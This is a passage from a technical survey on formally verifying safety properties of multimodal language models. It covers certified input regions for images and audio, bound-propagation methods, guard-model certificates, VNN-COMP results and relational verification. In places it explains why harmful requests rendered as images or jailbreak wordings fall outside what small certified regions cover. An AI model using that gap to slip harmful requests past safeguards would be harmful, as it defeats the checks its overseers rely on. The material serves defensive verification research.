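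A proof over the token table covers every sequence of the table's rows, but a patch vector isn't one of those rows. Replacing each patch vector with the nearest row wouldn't extend the proof to images, because the model computes something different after the swap. When Shanbhag and colleagues did this for up to eight positions per image in PaliGemma-3B, the model gave those positions substantially more weight. They argue that the meaning stayed the same, but I doubt it, because the patch vectors are nearly at right angles to every row, so even the nearest row may mean something else.

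### Why distance is a poor guide to meaning

Most certificates for images cover a ball, the set of all images within a distance ε of a given one. Two distances are common, both with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any single value, and the ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For example, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) certifies an ℓ2 ball around one image while the text stays fixed.

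Suppose someone writes a request on a white canvas by turning 1,000 pixels black. Each of these pixels has three values that change from 1 to 0, so the ℓ2 distance from the blank canvas is √3000, or about 55. The ℓ∞ distance is 1, the largest possible. A common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or about 0.03, and changing every value in the image by that much gives an ℓ2 distance of only 18. Images of written requests therefore lie far outside the small balls that verifiers use, so a certificate around the blank canvas doesn't cover them.

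These balls are small only compared with the whole set. Around a mid-grey image, a budget of 8/255 allows 17 levels for each value, so the ball contains about 10^416,738 images. That is one in 10^398,904 of all images of this size.

Larger balls are much harder to certify, and they also start to include images that should get a different verdict:

| Change to the image | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance | Meaning |
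|---|---|---|---|
| Darken the white background by 0.1 | 58 | 0.1 | Same |
| Erase the request | 55 | 1 | Different |
| Move the request one pixel sideways | 77 | 1 | Same |

The last row assumes that the letters consist of separate vertical strokes one pixel wide, so moving them by one pixel turns 1,000 pixels white and another 1,000 black. Moving the request by one pixel is therefore a bigger change in ℓ2 distance than deleting it, and any ℓ2 ball around the original that contains the moved request also contains the blank image. A model that provably refuses everything in that ball would have to refuse the blank image too.

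*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) cites experiments with image classifiers in which robustness inside such balls did not imply robustness to spatial transformations. Researchers therefore measure rotations and similar changes by their own parameters, such as the angle of rotation.

### Sets built from transformations

A verifier can use the same idea to define its input set, for example as all rotations of one picture by up to 10 degrees in either direction. This set has one parameter instead of 338,688, so halving its range gives two pieces. It also better matches the set of images that share a meaning, as long as the range excludes rotations that change the meaning, such as the 180-degree turn that makes a 6 into a 9.

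Pixel values rise and fall irregularly as the angle changes, but fast verifiers need simple limits on each value. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), engineers at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, want to verify networks that detect runways during landing. In *Certified geometric robustness*, they enclose each pixel's value between two straight lines. Their tool, Super-DeepG, computes the pixel's value at a few sampled angles and fits a line below those values.

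Between two samples, the true value could still dip below the line, so the tool also bounds how fast the gap between value and line can change. Suppose the gap changes by at most 0.5 per degree, and the tool checks it at 100 evenly spaced angles across a range of 2 degrees. Every angle is then within 0.01 degrees of a checked one, so the gap can't be more than 0.005 below the smallest checked gap. The tool shifts the line to allow for this, does the same with a line above, and passes both lines to an existing verifier. The verifier then bounds the classifier's scores for every image between the lines.

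Of 100 test images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the network classified 98 correctly, and Super-DeepG certified all 98 for every rotation up to 30 degrees either way. It took 0.4 seconds per image, compared with 211 seconds for the older tool it builds on. Of 100 images from CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, the network classified 74 correctly without rotation, and Super-DeepG certified 65 for rotations up to 10 degrees. Results for scaling, shearing and small shifts were similar or better. On the harder TinyImageNet photographs, it certified 18% for rotations up to 5 degrees, using a network that had no special training for this.

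These results are good, but they fall far short of verifying a multimodal model. A TinyImageNet picture has 12,288 values, under 4% as many as a 336-by-336-pixel colour image, and the networks output a label rather than an answer. Each certificate also covers only the transformations of one starting picture.

Cohen and colleagues did not certify changes in brightness or rendered text. Brightness should be easier to certify than rendered text, because adding the same amount to every pixel value moves the image along a straight line until some values reach 0 or 1. Up to that point, the two enclosing lines can match the change exactly.

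How hard rendered text is to cover depends on whether its position or its wording varies. The earlier request of 200 by 20 pixels had 43,429 possible positions for one font and size. At ten runs a second, a computer could try all of them in 72 minutes without a verifier, but a thousand such requests would take 50 days. When the wording varies, changing even one letter changes the image abruptly, so no narrow pair of lines encloses many different texts.

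Photographs are worse, because nobody has a program with a few parameters that draws every photograph of a knife.

### One proof over a region of embedding space

Every channel ends in the same kind of vector, so a proof could start from those vectors. A verifier would take a region of embedding space that contains every vector any channel can produce, and prove that no sequence of vectors from the region leads to a harmful answer. This would cover text, images, audio and all their combinations without analyzing the encoders.

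The first task is to find such a region. Masry, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) point out in *AlignVLM* that ordinary projectors have no mechanism that keeps patch vectors within the region of the text embeddings. Their connector keeps them there by outputting, for each patch, a weighted average of the embeddings of all the tokens in the vocabulary, with positive weights that add up to 1.

For example, if three tokens have embeddings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 give the patch vector (0.3, 0.5), which lies inside the triangle they form. In general, this shape is called the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the embeddings. Masry and colleagues built the connector to improve document reading in models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, but it also gives a verifier a precisely defined region for both text and images.

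The property is probably false. The region contains the embeddings of every harmful request in every wording, including every jailbreak, and a single harmful answer refutes the property. In the Appen study, testers using text alone got harmful answers from all four models, so the property would be false for those models even without image inputs. The property also requires safe answers to every mixture of token embeddings, most of which no text or image produced during training.

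Changing the property doesn't solve this. A property that requires a refusal everywhere in the region fails on the harmless requests that a useful model must answer. Having a judge compare the answer with the request doesn't work either, because most points in the region have no request for the judge to read. The region is also huge. With 4,096 numbers per vector, as in Qwen3-8B, 576 patches give about 2.4 million numbers, seven times the number of pixel values in the image.

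A smaller region around chosen requests is more realistic. Casadio and colleagues tried this for text classifiers and encountered a problem they call the embedding gap. A region of embedding space is easy to define geometrically, but few of its points may correspond to real sentences. Small balls around known sentences contained few new sentences, while larger balls contained more but were harder to verify.

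Drawing boxes around a sentence and its rewordings gave better results on both counts, but a box can still contain the wrong sentences. When asked to reword a question about whether the user was talking to a human, the language model Vicuna produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is a different question.

A verifier for a text-only model can dismiss a counterexample as a false alarm if no sentence produces that point in the embedding space. In a multimodal model, an image might still produce that point, and the verifier would have to search for such an image to check.

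A region that followed the token embeddings closely would include fewer irrelevant points, but it may have no simple description. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested whether the surroundings of each token are roughly flat and smooth, and the test often rejected this hypothesis in several open models.

A more promising property to verify is that a separate guard model flags harmful prompts. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins and Ekka (2026) enclose the internal vectors of known harmful prompts in a region and prove that the guard flags every point in it. This property can hold because the region is meant to contain only harmful prompts, all of which the guard should flag.

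The proof also takes little computation, since it starts just before the guard's final step. Suppose the guard flags a prompt when 2a − b is above zero, and the region allows a from 1 to 2 and b from 0 to 1. The score is lowest at a = 1 and b = 1, where it equals 1, so the guard flags the entire region. Kezins and Ekka report coverage of 90% for a guard based on GPT-2 and 80% for one based on Llama-3.1-8B, but only 55% for BERT at its best threshold.

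The proof takes little compute because it skips almost all of the network, but this also means it can't show that a new harmful prompt will land in the region. The same method could work for a guard that reads images, but harmful images would need to land in the region too, and only tests can show how often they do.

### Audio and video

Like images, audio and video can be changed in small steps guided by gradients. At 16,000 samples a second and 16 bits per sample, one second of sound has 16,000 values with 65,536 possible levels each, which allows about 10^77,064 different recordings. A recording of between ten and eleven seconds has as many possibilities as the 336-pixel image. If a model samples two frames a second at that image size, a ten-second video has 6,773,760 pixel values, twenty times as many as one image, plus the soundtrack.

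Distance is just as misleading for sound. If a steady 500-hertz tone lasts one second and swings between −0.5 and 0.5, delaying it by a thousandth of a second flips the sign of every value. The delayed tone sounds the same to a listener, but its ℓ2 distance from the original is 89, while silence is only 45 away. Sets built from transformations, such as changes in volume, delay and speed, work better here too. But they have the same limit as with rendered text, because no smooth parameter turns one spoken sentence into another.

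With video, an attacker can also choose when something appears. A clip that shows a written request in only one of its twenty frames is still at an ℓ2 distance of 55 from the clean clip. If the model skips that frame, the request has no effect, so the property has to specify how the model picks its frames.

Researchers have studied attacks on audio and video much less than attacks on images. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) compares 65 studies in detail. Of these, 58 involved images or video, but only nine involved audio and only four specifically targeted video.

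## Computing guaranteed bounds on a network's output

Given a property and a set of inputs, a verifier has to find the worst output the network can produce for any input in the set. The network's activation functions make this difficult. The most common one in verification research is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(0.3) = 0.3 and ReLU(−0.3) = 0.

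One tiny network is enough to compare the main methods:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are the brightnesses of two pixels, each between 0.4 and 0.6, and y is a harm score that must stay below 0.25. The largest value y can reach is 0.2, so the property is true, but not every method can prove it.

### Exact solving

A ReLU is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. Once a verifier has fixed which ReLUs are on, the network becomes a linear function. Finding its maximum is then a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. Two ReLUs give four cases:

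| First ReLU | Second ReLU | y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2x₁ − 1 | 0.2 |
| on | off | x₁ − x₂ | 0.2 |
| off | on | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 0.2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

The number of cases doubles with every ReLU. Each network in ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions, has 300 ReLUs and so about 2 × 10^90 cases.

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, avoids listing every combination of on and off ReLUs. It assumes the opposite of the property, here y ≥ 0.25, and searches for an input that satisfies it. It first treats each ReLU's input and output as two separate numbers and looks for values that satisfy all the linear constraints. For the toy network, it might choose x₁ = x₂ = 0.5 and set both ReLU outputs to 0.125. But both ReLU inputs are then 0, so the outputs should also be 0. Reluplex changes one of the mismatched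 numbers, repairs any linear constraint that this breaks, and repeats. If the same ReLU keeps failing, it splits the problem into an on case and an off case. It ends either with values that satisfy all the linear constraints and ReLUs, which are a counterexample, or with a contradiction in every case, which is a proof.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues note in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that the original runs on ACAS Xu took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. At the 2026 contest, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem.

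Mixed-integer programming is another exact method. It describes each ReLU by linear constraints and one variable δ that must be 0 or 1. In the toy network, each ReLU's input z lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and the constraints on its output a are:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ 0.2δ, a ≤ z + 0.2(1 − δ)

If δ = 1, the second and fourth constraints force a = z. If δ = 0, the first and third force a = 0. A general-purpose solver searches for the largest y over all choices of δ. It can discard many choices without examining them, but in the worst case its running time doubles with each additional ReLU.

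### Interval propagation

Interval propagation costs only about as much as two ordinary runs of the network. It computes the lowest and highest possible value of each number, layer by layer:

1. x₁ − x₂ is at most 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and at least −0.2.
2. x₁ + x₂ − 1 is at most 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 and at least −0.2.
3. Each ReLU output is therefore between 0 and 0.2.
4. The sum y is therefore between 0 and 0.4.

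Since the bound of 0.4 is above 0.25, the verifier returns "unknown". The bound is too high because the two ReLUs can't both reach 0.2 at once. The first reaches it only when x₂ = 0.4, and the second only when x₂ = 0.6. Intervals don't record that both ReLUs depend on the same x₂, which is also why they failed on the two cancelling copies earlier.

### Linear relaxation

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps the link by bounding each ReLU with straight lines. For an input z between −0.2 and 0.2, the ReLU never rises above the line from (−0.2, 0) to (0.2, 0.2), which is 0.5z + 0.1. Adding the lines for both ReLUs gives:

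y ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1 + 0.5(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.1 = x₁ − 0.3

Now x₂ cancels, and since x₁ is at most 0.6, y is at most 0.3. This bound is better than 0.4 but still too high. Mixed-integer programming gives the same line if δ can take fractional values, because adding the two upper constraints on a gives 2a ≤ z + 0.2.

In a deep network, CROWN works backwards from the output, replacing each layer's neurons with linear bounds in terms of the previous layer, until only the inputs are left. A ReLU whose input range doesn't include zero needs no approximation, because it is either on or off for the whole input set.

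The line below a ReLU can have any slope α between 0 and 1, since ReLU(z) ≥ αz for all of these values. With α = 1 for both ReLUs, the lower bound on y is 2x₁ − 1, which can be as low as −0.2. With α = 0, the bound is 0, the true minimum. A refinement named α-CROWN searches for the slopes that give the tightest bound. Every slope in this range gives a valid bound, so any resulting proof is correct even if a poor search leaves the bound loose.

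Some tools use zonotopes instead of lines. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines a zonotope as the set of points reached by starting at a centre and moving independently along each of several directions, within fixed limits. In the toy network, x₁ = 0.5 + 0.1e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.1e₂, where e₁ and e₂ range from −1 to 1. The e₂ term enters the two ReLUs with opposite signs and cancels in the sum, so a zonotope also gives an upper bound of 0.3.

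### Branch and bound

The linear bound reaches 0.3 at x₁ = 0.6, but the network's output there is 0.2, so this is a false alarm. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the standard remedy. The verifier splits the problem in two at one ReLU, bounds each half again, and keeps splitting any half it can't settle.

Splitting the toy network at the first ReLU gives two halves. When that ReLU is off, y is just the second ReLU, which is at most 0.2, so this half is finished. When it is on, the first ReLU is exactly x₁ − x₂ and only the second needs a line:

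y ≤ (x₁ − x₂) + 0.5(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.1 = 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.4

The maximum is still 0.3, at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, so the split hasn't lowered the bound here. The verifier splits this half again at the second ReLU. With the first ReLU on, y is at most 0.2 whether the second is on or off. Every piece now has y below 0.25, which completes the proof.

This took three final pieces, while exact solving took four cases. The saving is small here, but in a large network one good split can make thousands of later ones unnecessary. The choice of which ReLU to split therefore matters a lot, but trying every candidate would take too long. Fukuda and colleagues explain that tools instead use numbers they have already computed to estimate how much each neuron loosens the bound.

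For ReLU networks, branch and bound is complete, because in the worst case it splits every undecided ReLU, and the resulting cases are exact. The strongest tool, α,β-CROWN, bounds many pieces at once on a graphics processor. The β stands for extra multipliers that include the conditions of each split, such as x₁ ≥ x₂, in the bound. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN also uses mixed-integer programming.

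### What a vision-language model adds

Both the image encoder and the language model are usually transformers, which contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. Most of the difficulty comes from attention, the step that moves information between positions in the sequence. Each position has three vectors, called the query, key and value. The model multiplies each number in one position's query by the matching number in another's key, then adds the products to get a score. Softmax turns a position's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values.

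A ReLU network only multiplies uncertain numbers by fixed weights, but attention multiplies two uncertain numbers by each other. Linear bounds exist for such products, but they can be loose. For example, if a query number and a key number each lie between 0 and 1, their product is at most the smaller of the two. When both are 0.5, this bound is 0.5, while the product is 0.25. In general, the error of the best linear bounds can reach a quarter of the product of the two ranges' widths, so doubling both widths quadruples it. An attention score is often the sum of 128 products divided by √128, so its total error can reach 2.8 with widths of 1 and 11.3 with widths of 2.

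*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this error by representing each product exactly as a polynomial. However, multiplying two expressions of 100 terms each produces 10,000 terms, so for deep networks the method keeps only the largest terms and bounds the rest with intervals.

Softmax takes the exponential of each score, so a score error of 2.8 can change the ratio between two weights by a factor of 17. Linear bounds exist for exponentials and for division, but bounding each weight separately ignores the fact that the weights add up to 1. Suppose two scores each lie between 0 and 1, which puts each weight between 0.27 and 0.73, and the two values being averaged are both 10. The weighted average is always 10, but separate bounds put it between 5.4 and 14.6. Zhang and colleagues restore the constraint that the weights sum to 1 and prove that this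 can make a failed certification succeed.

Transformers also use layer normalisation, which subtracts a vector's average and divides by its standard deviation, which depends on every number in the vector. If the lower bound on this divisor is close to zero, the upper bound on the result becomes huge. Zhang and colleagues limit the error at each layer by using the fact that no number in a normalised vector of length d can exceed √(d − 1) in size, whatever the input. For the 768-number vectors of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, this limit is 27.7, while the numbers themselves are typically around 1, so the bound is sound but gives almost no information about the input.

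Depth makes all of these errors worse, because the loose output range of one layer becomes the input range of the next. If each of 32 layers made the range 1.5 times as wide, the last range would be about 430,000 times as wide as the first. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) objects that bounds on the rate of change of each layer's output also become too pessimistic across layers.

Generation is the hardest part to bound, because each token the model picks becomes part of its next input. If a verifier can prove that the model picks the same token for every input in the set, it can treat that token as fixed and continue. Otherwise, it can follow each possible token separately, but with two candidates at every step, a 100-token answer has about 10^30 branches. It could instead enclose both candidates' embeddings in one region, but the uncertainty at that position would then be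 as large as the difference between two words and would carry into all later layers and steps.

### Attempts on GPT-2

Zhang and colleagues computed bounds through all of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, and claim to be the first to do so. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million, they certified 41.1% of cases, taking about 45 minutes each. Attacks had found no counterexample in 90.9% of all cases, so the method failed to certify more than half of those that might have been provable.

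The paper calls all its certificates sound, but this claim is too strong for anything beyond the first layer. For later layers, the method replaces the layers before them with a linear function and estimates the remaining error from samples, with a safety factor of 1.5 or 2, so it can miss the worst case. There is also a fully proven error bound, but on a four-layer test network it was at least 75 times as large as the estimate. Attacks on 450 certified or uncertified cases found no contradiction, which is good evidence but not proof.

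The certified changes were also small. A change of 0.001 to 0.002 in every embedding number is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so these certificates don't cover replacing even one word.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) write that verifiers don't yet scale to a full language model, because bounds that pass through attention often become too loose to be useful. They instead verify single layers of GPT-2 and propose to join the results. For each block of layers, a verifier would choose a box of possible input vectors and prove that the block maps its box into the next block's box. For example, if the first block is proven to map every number in [0, 1] into [0, 2], and the proof for the second block covers inputs in [0, 3], the two proofs combine into one. In their experiments, the boxes don't fit together yet. At layer 6, for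 example, the box was about five times too small.

Their tests also show why better bounds alone wouldn't be enough. Replacing one word in a sentence with a synonym changed the model's most likely next token in 21% of cases. A property that requires the same next token for all synonyms is false for those sentences.

### How hard the problem is in the worst case

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but no known method finds one quickly for every network, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

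Verifying a network can be as hard as solving a logic puzzle, and a contest benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe shows this by turning such puzzles into networks. A puzzle consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and a solver has to make all of them true. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each letter, where 1 means true and 0 means false. For this clause, a ReLU can compute ReLU(C − A − B), which is 1 when C is true and A and B are false, and 0 for every other true-or-false combination. If the sum of these ReLUs over all clauses can reach 0, the puzzle has a solution. More ReLUs detect fractional inputs, so that these don't count as solutions. A verifier that could settle every such network quickly could also solve every such puzzle quickly, and puzzles of this type are the classic NP-complete problem.

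Transformers are harder still in theory. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange asked whether any input makes a given transformer encoder produce a chosen output. With unlimited numerical precision and input length, the question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it for every encoder. With the fixed-width numbers that real computers use, it becomes decidable, but for some classes of encoders it is NEXPTIME-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem in NEXPTIME, a class that provably includes problems harder than any in NP.

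*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* points out that a method limited to running a model and looking at its answers must, in the worst case, try every text up to the chosen length. A verifier that uses the weights can do better on many networks, as the ACAS Xu results show.

All these results describe the worst case over all networks of a given kind, so a particular multimodal model may still be verifiable. But they make it unlikely that a general method will be fast for every network and property, so progress depends on networks and properties whose structure makes verification easier.

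### Where the tools stand

The VNN-COMP competition tests every tool on the same networks and properties, with the same time limits and on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Of the seven ranked tools, α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third.

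The 2026 contest had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again with 2,344 points, followed by Vibecheck with 2,279, PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. Vibecheck was a newcomer that two people at Stony Brook University had built in two months by directing Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. On the regular track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

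These are impressive results, but on small networks. The last column of this table compares them with a multimodal model of 8 billion parameters, such as Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Uncertain inputs | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 58 times larger |
| Image generators | up to 68 million | 5 | at least 118 times larger |
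| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | over 100,000 times larger |
| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | 30 | about 2 million times larger |

VGG16 was the largest network in both years and has been in the contest since 2022. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG16 properties, with a time limit averaging 20 minutes per property. However, VGG16 outputs one label and has no attention layers. The larger image generators have only five uncertain inputs, so they are much easier to split than their size suggests.

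The vision transformers are a better guide to multimodal models, and the tools did much worse on them. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark and cut the networks down to two or three layers with three attention heads. It also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is linear after training because it then uses fixed numbers. Each property allows every pixel value to change by at most 1/255. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 properties, and Vibecheck proved 111.

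The language benchmark comes from Casadio and colleagues and uses their boxes around sentences and rewordings. It has two small classifiers, one for questions about whether the user is talking to a human and one for medical queries. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 problems within 20 seconds each, but 662 of the properties were false. The proof does not cover the separate language model that turns sentences into the classifiers' inputs.

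A benchmark with "multimodal" in its name was new in 2026. Two tools, again α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, found counterexamples to all 50 of its properties. The tools can therefore handle at least one network of this kind, but these results give no evidence that they can prove that a property holds for it.

Memory would also be an obstacle. No graphics processor in the contest had more than 24 GB. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 32 GB when stored as 32-bit numbers, and the verifier needs additional memory for the bounds.

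### Wrong answers

A correct answer earns 10 points at VNN-COMP and a wrong one loses 150. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues list 955 wrong answers by Agate, 94 by NeuralSAT, 58 by nnenum, 14 by SuperSimple, 10 by ACT, 2 by SobolBox and one each by CORA and α,β-CROWN. These totals include missing or invalid counterexamples, which are much less dangerous than false proofs. Agate's author, for example, blames a last-minute bug that damaged its counterexamples.

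ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs of all 200 vision transformer properties, 77 more than the winner. It may have a much better method for transformers, or it may have a bug. The results don't show which, because the organisers can usually catch a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the properties for which an attack found one. ACT did give wrong answers on two other benchmarks, so its score here is somewhat suspect.

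Two benchmarks are meant to catch such errors. One is the set of logic puzzles, whose answers the designers know in advance. The other, SoundnessBench, contains false properties with counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. On SoundnessBench, NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers and α,β-CROWN gave one. A proof that a small, independent program can check would be a better safeguard, and the organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

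### Rounding errors

A correct proof about exact arithmetic may not hold on a real computer, which rounds its results. The toy network's exact maximum is 0.2, so the property y ≤ 0.2 is true. But at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.5, a computer using standard 64-bit numbers gets 0.20000000000000007, which appears to be a counterexample.

A threshold of 0.25 leaves plenty of room for an error this small. Large models have much less room because they often run in 16-bit formats. In one common format, bfloat16, the next number after 1 is about 1.008. The order of additions also affects the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, so a model can give slightly different scores for the same input. A certificate for a deployed model therefore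 needs a margin that covers the rounding errors of the hardware and number format it runs on.

The verifier also rounds, and it is no longer sound if it rounds an upper bound down. Rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down can prevent this. PyRAT's developers claim soundness under rounding only for computations on an ordinary processor, but the leading tools use graphics processors for speed.

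Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the input limits, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 contest required inputs to satisfy their limits exactly. A counterexample whose output missed the required value by up to 0.0001 still earned points, but it no longer counted against another tool's proof. The organisers' reference computer also rounds its results, so a borderline case like the toy network's could still pass as a genuine counterexample. Ladner and colleagues concede that any such rule depends on the implementation.

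### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can also change the network so that simple bounds become tight. If the second ReLU of the toy network computed x₁ + x₂ − 1.2 instead of x₁ + x₂ − 1, it would output 0 for the whole input set. Intervals would then give y ≤ 0.2 without lines or splits. But the changed network would compute a different function, and its answers might be worse.

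Certified training makes many such changes automatically. Ordinary training reduces a network's error on each training image. Certified training also reduces the largest error that the bounds allow anywhere within a distance ε of the image. Ladner and colleagues list results for networks trained with a recent method of this type, where ε is an ℓ∞ distance:

| Images | ε | Correct | Correct and certified |
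|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of CIFAR10 images correctly. Certified training at ε = 8/255 lowers that accuracy by more than 30 percentage points and still leaves most images without a certificate.

Part of the shortfall comes from the verifier. A wider network for CIFAR10 at ε = 2/255 classified 85.4% of images correctly, but α,β-CROWN certified only 60.3% and reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on another 14.3%. If the wider network is robust on most of the images that timed out, it is more robust than the narrower one, but nobody can prove this yet.

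For language models, the evidence covers only components. Ladner and Althoff included bounds in the training objective of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers use to interpret GPT-2's internal vectors. This reduced the proven limit on the autoencoder's error by about 90%, but did not change GPT-2 itself.

Applying such training to a whole transformer may damage the abilities that make it useful. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that strict limits on how fast outputs can change force attention to spread its weights too evenly. To copy an account number from a photographed invoice, for example, a model must put nearly all its attention on a few patches and shift it abruptly from one digit to the next.

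## Comparing two runs of the same network

The bounds in the previous section cover one run of a network at a time. Consistency between channels is a property of two runs, one on a text and one on a matching image, and separate bounds on each run are usually too loose to prove consistency. Relational verification addresses such properties, but nearly all the work so far concerns small classifiers that receive two similar inputs of the same type.

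### Self-composition

The simplest method is self-composition, which combines two copies of the network into one larger network with inputs x and x′ and outputs f(x) and f(x′). A property of two runs of f is then a property of one run of the larger network, so an ordinary verifier can check it.

The usual test case is global robustness. Fukuda and colleagues call a network (ε, δ)-globally robust if its outputs for x and x′ differ by at most δ whenever each input value differs by at most ε. An ordinary robustness certificate fixes x and varies only x′, but global robustness lets both vary over the whole input set.

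Copying the network doubles the number of ReLUs, which squares the number of on-off cases. For an ACAS Xu network, that means about 4 × 10^180 cases instead of 2 × 10^90. Fast bounds avoid listing the cases, but they can leave out how the two runs are related. Suppose the network is a single ReLU, x lies between 0 and 1, and x′ is within 0.1 of x. Then x′ lies between −0.1 and 1.1. Separate bounds put ReLU(x) between 0 and 1 and ReLU(x′) between 0 and 1.1, which allows the outputs to differ by up to 1.1. But a difference of 1.1 would need x = 0 and x′ = 1.1, which are more than 0.1 apart. A ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so the outputs actually differ by at most 0.1.

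In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) combined self-composition with Marabou, a verifier that works much like Reluplex. They weakened the property because requiring the same class for all nearby inputs would force one class everywhere. Their version applies only when the network's confidence on input x, its highest class probability, is above a threshold κ. The network may still change its classification near a decision boundary, as long as its confidence there is low. A consistency property for text and images could use the same exemption for borderline requests.

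The networks had up to 50 neurons and classified people from tables of personal data. For a credit-risk network, the verifier found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75. It proved the other three networks robust above 0.5, in 50 seconds or less per query.

Athavale and colleagues also tested fairness, which requires the network to assign the same class to two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute such as ethnicity. Channel consistency is similar, except that the two inputs differ in the form of the request. On a network trained to predict reoffending, the verifier took 26 seconds to find a counterexample at a threshold of 0.99, but nearly three hours to prove fairness above 0.999.

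This treatment of confidence would be too inaccurate for a language model. Marabou can't compute softmax exactly, so the method estimates the top probability from the highest score and the runner-up, assuming that every other class scores as high as the runner-up. With two classes, this assumption adds no error. With ten, the estimate can be too low by 0.5, and with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, by 0.995. A token with a true probability of 0.99 could get an estimate below 0.001.

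### Tracking the difference

RaVeN, a verifier from 2024, computes bounds on the difference between the two runs at every neuron, alongside the ordinary bounds. Fukuda and colleagues describe the steps:

1. At the input, every difference lies between −ε and ε.
2. A linear layer multiplies the differences by its weights. Its constants cancel, because both runs add the same ones.
3. At a ReLU, two straight lines enclose the possible differences between the outputs.

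The toy network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), shows how much this helps. Suppose the two runs may differ by up to 0.01 in each pixel, and call these differences Δ₁ and Δ₂. The inputs of the ReLUs then differ by Δ₁ − Δ₂ and Δ₁ + Δ₂, both between −0.02 and 0.02. If the inputs of a ReLU differ by d in this range, its outputs differ by at most 0.5d + 0.01. Adding the two lines gives:

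gap ≤ 0.5(Δ₁ − Δ₂) + 0.01 + 0.5(Δ₁ + Δ₂) + 0.01 = Δ₁ + 0.02 ≤ 0.03

| Method | Largest gap it allows |
|---|---|
| Exact range of y, taken separately for each run | 0.2 |
| Intervals on the differences | 0.04 |
| Lines on the differences | 0.03 |
| True value | 0.02 |

RaVeN also uses the ordinary bounds where they help. For example, if a ReLU's input is negative in both runs, both outputs are 0 and so is their difference.

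### One change applied to many inputs

Some relational properties involve more than two runs. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single change that an attacker adds to many images to make the network misclassify as many of them as possible. The verifier has to prove how many images the network still classifies correctly under the worst such change.

Suppose an attacker applies the same change δ, between −0.1 and 0.1, to two images, giving them scores of 0.05 + δ and 0.05 − δ. The network misclassifies an image when its score is negative. Each score can fall to −0.05, so checking the images separately can't verify either one. But the two scores always average 0.05, so the network classifies at least one of the images correctly for any δ.

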